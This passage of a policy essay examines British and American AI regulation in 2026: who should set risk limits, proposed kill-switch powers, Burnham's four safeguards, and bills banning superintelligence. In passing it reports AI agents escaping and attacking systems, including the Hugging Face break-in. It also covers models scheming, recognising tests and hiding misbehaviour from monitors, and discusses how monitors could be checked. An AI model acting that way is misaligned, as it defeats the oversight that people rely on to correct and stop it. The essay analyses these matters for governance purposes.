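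Voters can remove ministers who accept too much risk or too little. But ministers' attention shifts, and they want investment from the companies they would be restraining. LBC reports that Burnham admitted he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet", yet within about four months of taking office he was promising to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda.

An international body could stop countries from competing to have the laxest rules, and could deal with AI agents that escape in one country and attack another. But it would need the consent of the United States and China, and voters could not remove it.

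Ministers have the best claim to set the limit for Britain, provided they put it to a vote in Parliament and publish it before they know whose model it will stop. A regulator could then apply it.

### The bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government had introduced no such bill by December 2025. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article by a supporter of the promise, blamed "competing priorities". In July 2026 a minister told the House of Lords about a different measure, a "regulation for growth Bill" to ensure that Britain's rules helped the economy benefit from AI.

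Parliament was divided on whether to have a general AI law. In a June debate, a peer who called for a cross-sector AI bill attacked the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach", according to Westminster Brief. Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator (Hansard, 2026). He preferred to have existing regulators adopt shared principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. His approach avoids creating a new bureaucracy, but it is the 2023 policy and still leaves nobody responsible for a model until someone puts it to a particular use.

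### A limit based on human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the same criticism in September 2026, and added that no regulator has the power to test a system before release or to prevent the release if the risk is unacceptable. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* sets out a law with graded duties:

- The law would prohibit some uses outright, after a public consultation on which ones. Subliminal techniques and some kinds of profiling are candidates.
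- Other systems with a high risk of violating human rights would need approval in advance.
- Everyone who designs, modifies or uses a system would have to take steps to prevent "an unacceptable risk to human rights", with heavier duties for graver risks.
- Low-risk systems would face few requirements.

A single independent body would write codes of practice, monitor harms and punish offenders. Narayan had told the committee in February that AI was more like the internet than a medicine. Its members were evidently not persuaded, since they proposed prior approval, which is how Britain regulates medicines.

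Human rights are a fairly clear guide to which uses of AI are unacceptable. A government can ban subliminal manipulation, for example, without estimating how many people the manipulation would harm. Human rights are less helpful for judging a general-purpose model that has a small chance of contributing to a disaster, because almost any powerful technology puts somebody's right to life at some risk. The independent body would have to decide how much risk was unacceptable, so the committee would in effect give a regulator much of the political decision.

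### Ten gaps and three jobs

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee divided the work differently in *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, published in November 2026. It wanted Britain to adopt AI quickly, and calculated from OECD figures that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But it thought that businesses, especially small ones, would adopt AI more confidently with better protection. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, summarises the ten weaknesses that the committee found in British safeguards:

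1. Nobody has defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds.
2. The state has no legal power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are too weak.
5. Developers of high-risk systems do not have to produce an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deployment.
6. They do not have to report incidents and near misses.
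7. The state cannot restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for models whose release nobody can reverse.
9. Victims lack adequate ways to hold companies liable and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack enough protection.

The missing definitions matter most, because a regulator with all the other powers would still need to know when to use them. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each decides for itself what counts as unsafe.

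Under the committee's proposals, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the requirements. The regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment.

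Nobody in Britain was required to act on AISI's December finding about OpenAI's Astra models. Under the committee's scheme, such a finding would go to a regulator, which could suspend the service if the models' safeguards fell short of a standard ministers had already published. The committee also insists that companies and the public should know who set the limit, what evidence they used and how to challenge it.

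Keeping AISI separate from the regulator lets its scientists continue helping companies fix flaws without also having to punish the companies for them. But Britain would then need experts on frontier models in both bodies. If the regulator could not attract them, it would repeat AISI's conclusions, and AISI would in effect be making the decisions.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The government normally has two months to reply to such a report. Reynolds warned in early December that Britain might lose its access to the best models if testing were compulsory, which suggests that the reply will be cautious.

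### A power to switch systems off

Meanwhile, in May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding an emergency power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the support of 11 MPs from several parties, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights and has a separate bill to ban superintelligence.

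*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let regulations give the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

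The amendment has better protections against abuse than most emergency powers. The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days. If the government itself closed premises or turned off systems because an operator was breaking the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills.

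Sobel's proposal is narrower than its supporters suggest. The AI system that causes the emergency must be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A laboratory's private research model, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, would apparently not count, although Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said the proposal would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who proposed a similar power in the Lords, wanted to halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". Sobel's version could easily take effect too late for that, because it requires a compromised network first.

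The government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September. The Cabinet Office argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop anyone from developing or misusing it abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who takes the dangers very seriously, agreed that a kill switch would do little to protect people from superintelligences created in the United States. The technology industry had mixed views. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that British firms would also need to rely less on foreign technology. An executive at the security company Okta said that everyone wants a "big red button", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping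 New AI Security Plans*.

A power to shut down AI systems in Britain would be useful even though the Cabinet Office is right that it would not stop systems in other countries. If an agent in a British data centre were attacking hospitals, someone should be able to stop it within minutes. A better objection is that the same data centre might also store the hospitals' records. Ministers would need to be able to switch off one system without shutting down the rest of the building, and to know in advance what else would fail.

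### What the Lords tried to add

Peers proposed several other ways to bring AI into the Bill. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service covers generative AI, and one from Lord Tarassenko that would make digital service providers follow AISI's guidance when they rely on AI products. Lord Clement-Jones proposed giving AISI powers to set standards, inspect and enforce, which would have combined the jobs that the Commons committee wants to keep apart. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government resisted a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

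The government's own amendments, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let the secretary of state order providers of essential services to stop using, remove, disable or modify a supplier's product if it created a risk to national security. The power would apply whether or not the supplier was in Britain, so a minister could presumably order an energy company to disconnect an American AI model.

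The ministers who said that Britain could not turn AI off were also seeking power to do so for the organisations where a failure would do most damage. They could issue an order only if they considered it necessary and proportionate, but they could keep it secret and withhold their reasons on national security grounds. Sobel's amendment would have made the minister explain a shutdown to Parliament within a week.

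The government's October clause on AI agents goes further in one respect, by seeking information from developers. Smith says that ministers could punish companies that refused to provide it, and that the developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could come within the Bill as a "critical supplier". Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so much of the detail is still to come.

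### Burnham's four safeguards

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on four safeguards. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists them, in substance, as follows:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
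2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the reach of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027. AISI will publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

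No regulator could certify today that an AI system does what people want. AISI told Burnham in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI added that no known method can fully ensure that models act as their developers intend, as HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* reports.

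It is easier to check whether people can notice a problem and step in. An inspector could stage 1,000 forbidden actions, count how many the company's monitors catch, and time how long staff take to stop the system. OpenAI would clearly have broken a rule requiring a stop within 30 minutes of detection in its September incident, when stopping the work took more than two hours. The staged test is less informative about a model that hides its misbehaviour better than the inspectors hide their staged actions.

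Prompt reporting is also easy to check, once somebody has defined an incident. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks on essential services, and an inspector only has to check the time of the report against the deadline. Openness about risks is much harder to check, because an outsider cannot see what a company has left out. A regulator would need the company's internal records and employees who felt safe to talk, which the Commons committee's proposals on access and whistleblowers could provide.

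Burnham's demand for independent checks is the easiest to judge, because experts either got in, saw what they asked for and published their findings, or they did not. But as the demand is worded, a company could meet it even if the experts found that it was failing to manage the risks. Experts must be able to check, but the demand sets no consequence for a bad finding.

The safeguard about public confidence is closer to a slogan. Polls could measure confidence, but people can trust a dangerous system or fear a safe one. Bad actors could also misuse AI built for medicine, since a model that helps design vaccines may also help design pathogens. Taken literally, this safeguard would forbid every open-weight release, because developers cannot keep open-weight models from bad actors. A regulator could enforce a narrower version, such as a limit on the share of misuse attempts that succeed.

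AISI's standards may turn some of these phrases into tests. Those tests will need pass marks, but none of the four safeguards specifies how much risk may remain. If AISI sets the pass marks, its scientists will be making the choice that Kyle said was not theirs. The new Cabinet committee would be better placed to make it.

### Can the G20 agree?

Burnham told the United Nations in September that "elected governments" must take the fundamental decisions about AI, and offered Britain as an "honest broker" for one set of global standards. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", according to Hughes in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs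 is a strong and smart president.

Burnham also declined to join an initiative on global rules led by Norway and Finland, although more than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, called these countries Britain's natural allies and said Burnham should have signed. Jones thought AISI's special access to American models partly explained the government's wish to stay aligned with Washington. If he is right, Britain feels less free to act on AISI's findings because it wants to keep the access that makes AISI useful.

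The G20 is still a reasonable place to try, because both the United States and China belong to it. American officials might accept language like that of Trump's White House Accord if it were not binding. A non-binding agreement would spread good practice but would leave each company to define adequate safeguards for itself, as the Seoul commitments did.

### How much power Britain has

Narayan admitted in October that much of the technology Britain will depend on comes from abroad. According to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the minister argued that if the state cannot "exercise meaningful control" over this technology, neither can the people it represents. Sceptics conclude that a British limit would have no practical effect or, worse, would drive the best models away.

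The usual reply is that Britain already regulates many foreign products sold here, including cars and medicines. Stuart Harvey, who runs a British data company, told ITPro that the country does not need the laboratories' permission and should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". Officials have already threatened to legislate if developers do not give Britain full visibility of new models. That threat would be more credible if Labour had kept its 2024 promise.

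How far this power extends depends on what Britain asks for. An American developer that made £2 billion a year in profit from British customers (an invented figure) would probably accept an inspection that cost £20 million. But if a British regulator asked it to delay a worldwide release by three months, at a cost of £5 billion, it would launch everywhere except Britain.

There is some evidence about how stricter rules affect the availability of models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU has binding rules for frontier models and Britain has none, yet the difference is only four percentage points. That difference might matter a great deal if the missing models were the ones British engineers needed to defend hospitals, but it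 does not suggest that companies would leave Britain if they had to report incidents.

Britain could also try to become less dependent. The journalist Tom Ough argues that it could narrow the gap with the United States and China by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. This would take years and give ministers another reason to worry about strict rules on open-weight models.

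For now, Britain could realistically demand evidence, access for testers and incident reports from any developer that wants British customers, and could keep an unsafe model out of its hospitals and power stations. The Commons committee's power to pause training would work only for training in Britain. Ministers would need the American government's agreement to stop a dangerous training run in California.

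## Prohibition until safety is shown

Some legislators in Britain and the United States want to ban the most dangerous training runs instead of regulating them. They are targeting artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. Unlike a safety case, which lets a developer justify one model for one use, a prohibition rules out a whole class of systems, however good a developer's safeguards are.

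The argument has three premises:

1. Superintelligence could cause harm that is total and irreversible, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.
2. No known safeguard is adequate to prevent that harm.
3. Nobody should take such a risk until an adequate safeguard exists.

If all three are true, the development of superintelligence should stop. This argument depends on the danger being credible, but not on an estimate of its probability. That is an advantage when experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100.

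### Could the harm be total?

Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that President Trump has dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "HOAX". Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* objects that superintelligent systems do not exist and that today's AI is a tool that does not act independently.

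A ban on superintelligence would be little use once somebody had built it, so the fact that it does not exist yet is a weak objection to a ban. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also doing more than a tool does. But breaking into a company's computers is far easier than defeating an army, and nobody has shown that more capable agents could defeat one. The evidence makes total harm a credible possibility but does not establish that it is likely.

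A better objection is that delay also leads to deaths. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the American bill, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". If it would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300.

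That is a small reduction, but a year's delay might not achieve it if nobody learned anything about safety in that time. The case for a ban therefore depends on what researchers could do during it.

### Is every known safeguard inadequate?

AISI's warning to Burnham about the limits of current safety techniques supports this premise well. Safeguards have improved, and OpenAI and Apollo Research cut scheming to a rate of just under 1%, but even that would be far too high for a system that could do irreversible harm.

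Critics can reply that engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and correcting the fault. If the law stops them from building more capable systems, they may never find the safeguards that would end the ban. This is a serious problem, but trial and error is a poor method when people might not survive the first failure. The problem is also not yet pressing, because researchers still cannot reliably tell whether today's models recognise when they are being tested, and they could work on that for years without a more capable model.

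Someone could accept all this and still oppose a ban because they think it would not work. If careful developers obeyed it and careless ones did not, it could make a catastrophe more likely. Amodei wants to slow development instead of stopping it, partly for this reason. Supporters of a ban can reply that it has to cover careless developers too, which requires a precise definition and, eventually, other countries' agreement.

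### The British bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who proposed the kill switch, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, and the details here come from its published draft.

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, or make them ineffective. Anyone who intentionally developed, deployed or operated one, or recklessly risked developing one, would commit an offence.

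Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources**, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, and every supplier would have to report suspicious use.
- **Skills**, namely hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in them, such as filtering the training data.
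- **Accelerants**, meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much more feasible. The only one named is automated AI research, and pursuing it would be a crime.

The ban on automated research covers only AI that shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research when no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could keep using AI agents if its researchers approved every stage. This line is fairly clear, but a researcher who approved 200 designs in an afternoon might satisfy the wording without having any real control over the research.

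The home secretary could send inspectors to test a model without letting the company watch, and could suspend work that risked contributing to a superintelligence. A separate emergency power would apply even to a developer that had broken no rule, for up to six months at a time. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and after a conviction the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Unlike Sobel's kill switch amendment, the draft gives companies no specific right to appeal a suspension.

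The ban would offer no way to obtain permission. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it meant to do good or had followed an industry safety code. When deciding whether a developer was reckless, a court would also disregard precautions meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one. The ban would also apply to the government.

This strictness could obstruct safety research. A scientist who trains a model to manipulate people, in order to test methods of detecting manipulation, is deliberately improving a precursor skill. The draft has no exemption for such work, even when AISI does it. Parliament could fix this by licensing supervised experiments.

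Under the draft, before making rules that impose precautions on developers, the home secretary would have to give Parliament evidence that they were "adequate to provide a reasonable degree of assurance" and no more restrictive than necessary. The home secretary would also have to review that case at least every six months.

The bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely do, because they get little parliamentary time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel, who belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians seeking binding rules for the most powerful AI, presents the bill mainly as a way to make ministers confront the danger.

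### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released its text on 23 September, narrowing the definition of superintelligence in between. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their later release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covered AI that exceeded human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

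The bill is stricter about precursors than the British draft. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, inside a company or outside it.

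The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get the department's approval before deploying it publicly. They could not get approval for superintelligence, because the ban on it would be permanent. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

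People who broke the law, including through recklessness, could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

The bill had not become law by early December, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, thinking some Republicans might support such a bill. The full bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it, so a shorter bill would need its own definition, perhaps one similar to the British rule about human approval.

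### Would GPT-6 Astra be legal?

Reason mainly objects that the American bill would outlaw AI already in use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because it succeeded against AISI's simulated company network.

Astra probably isn't a superintelligence under the British draft. The network it took over was undefended and belonged to a company, not to the police or the army. A prosecutor could still argue that a hostile state might use Astra to "circumvent" the police, since the definition does not require the system to act alone. That argument is weak, but people facing life imprisonment should not have to rely on a court to reject it.

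Astra clearly has the precursor skill of hacking. Under the British draft, possessing or selling Astra would not be a crime for that reason, but training it in Britain could have been. The draft presumes that work carries a substantial risk of developing superintelligence if it materially improves a precursor skill, and Astra did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test. Unless OpenAI had set out to improve the skill, prosecutors would still have to show that it had ignored the risk or accepted it unreasonably. The draft would therefore let most existing models stay on sale, but developers would risk prosecution for building their successors.

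Astra would be illegal to possess or deploy under the American bill, because the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers is one of the listed precursors. This is true whether or not Astra counts as a superintelligence, which depends on what "most domains" means and whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist. Astra would have qualified much more easily under the discarded wording, "match or exceed". Read literally, the bill might also prohibit almost any chatbot, since one that can write a convincing liar in a story has the capacity to deceive humans.

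Reason is therefore right about the American bill. Its own sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. They could reply that they mean the bill to cover such models, and that the department would supervise the removal of the dangerous abilities. But when Moonshot tried to remove hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro, most of it remained, and American companies that had downloaded the model could be breaking the law by keeping it. In practice, the bill would withdraw most of today's frontier AI, which is much more than its title suggests.

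### What would end the ban?

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Neither bill contains these conditions. The Statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted it in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

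The data centre bill's moratorium would instead last until Congress passed a broader AI law that expressly ended it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
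| British bill (ControlAI's draft) | Developing superintelligence, automating AI research | Nothing in the draft, so only a new Act |
| American bill, ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursors | Nothing, because the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
| American bill, pause | Developing other advanced AI | A working department with rules and a review process |
| Data centre bill | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A later law that ends it expressly |

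Only the Statement is strictly a prohibition until safety is shown. The American pause would end when an institution was ready, whether or not anyone had found an adequate safeguard. A company would then have to satisfy the department's rules, which would determine what counted as adequate.

The Statement's scientific condition is the more demanding of the two. It does not specify how much risk counts as "safely", who counts as a scientist or how many may disagree. The international panel behind Bengio's safety report could give a verdict, but its members would need evidence to judge, and nobody can test a safeguard on a superintelligence without first building one.

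Researchers would have to rely on indirect evidence. They might correctly predict, several times in a row, how a new generation of models would behave before testing it. They might also explain why their methods would keep working in a more capable system. Or they could hide harmful goals in models and ask independent teams to find them. If the teams found all 300 hidden goals in a trial, they could say with 95% confidence that they would miss no more than about 1 in 100. That estimate would apply only to models like the ones they had examined, and even a 1 in 100 chance of missing a superintelligence's harmful goal would be hard to call safe.

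So the condition could be met in principle, but only if scientists became much better at predicting what models will do. Defenders of a ban can fairly say that it is meant to last until then, but opponents have reason to worry that a few cautious experts could prolong it for decades.

Public support is easier to measure. Casar told NPR that in a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress, about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban and about 25% opposed one (WYSO, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, 2026). Supporters of a superintelligence project would need to reverse that majority. However, the Statement does not specify whose support counts, and Americans could approve a project that endangered people everywhere else.

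### If only one country stops

Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, doubts that China would follow if the United States limited its companies. Chinese developers are only months behind, so they could soon reach the point where American companies had stopped.

Casar replies that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow them too. This is partly right, but copying helps a company most while it is catching up. Once a Chinese laboratory reached the frontier, the pause would leave it without a model to copy, but it could still do its own research. Casar also wants export controls, which would help if they kept the necessary chips out of China.

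A British ban would have less direct effect. The draft covers work only if a substantial part of it takes place in Britain, so London-based Google DeepMind could move the forbidden research to California. The draft's supporters mainly want it to lead to a treaty. It would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year. Burnham's planned Manchester Compact is much more modest.

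The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes a general argument for acting at home first. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, which discusses a different American bill, MIRI accepts that one country's rules are not enough but thinks they would show other governments that the United States was serious. This is plausible, since a government that cannot inspect its own laboratories has little to offer in return for inspecting someone else's. But a country that had already stopped would have given up some of its bargaining power. A law that took effect only when the other side accepted inspections would avoid this, though it would leave development unrestricted until then.

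Some developers say they would accept a joint halt. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. The difficulty is knowing whether they are. Casar compares a treaty to the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, and large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide. But better software reduces the number of chips needed to train a model. Suppose training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips, inspectors can find any site with more than 10,000, and better methods halve the number needed each year. After about three years and four months, a country could train the model at a site the inspectors would miss.

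### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China discussed AI twice that autumn. President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the week that Sanders and Casar released their bill. Afterwards the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could be useful if an agent escaped in one country and attacked the other, because the first country's government could tell the second that it had not ordered the attack.

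The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China, in its account of the meeting, called for AI to remain "always under human control", she reported. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

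Neither government is known to have accepted inspections or any limit on what it may develop. Trump had told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to mean AI in general, which he had just renamed "super intelligence", so negotiators who wanted to ban superintelligence in the usual sense would need a different term for it.
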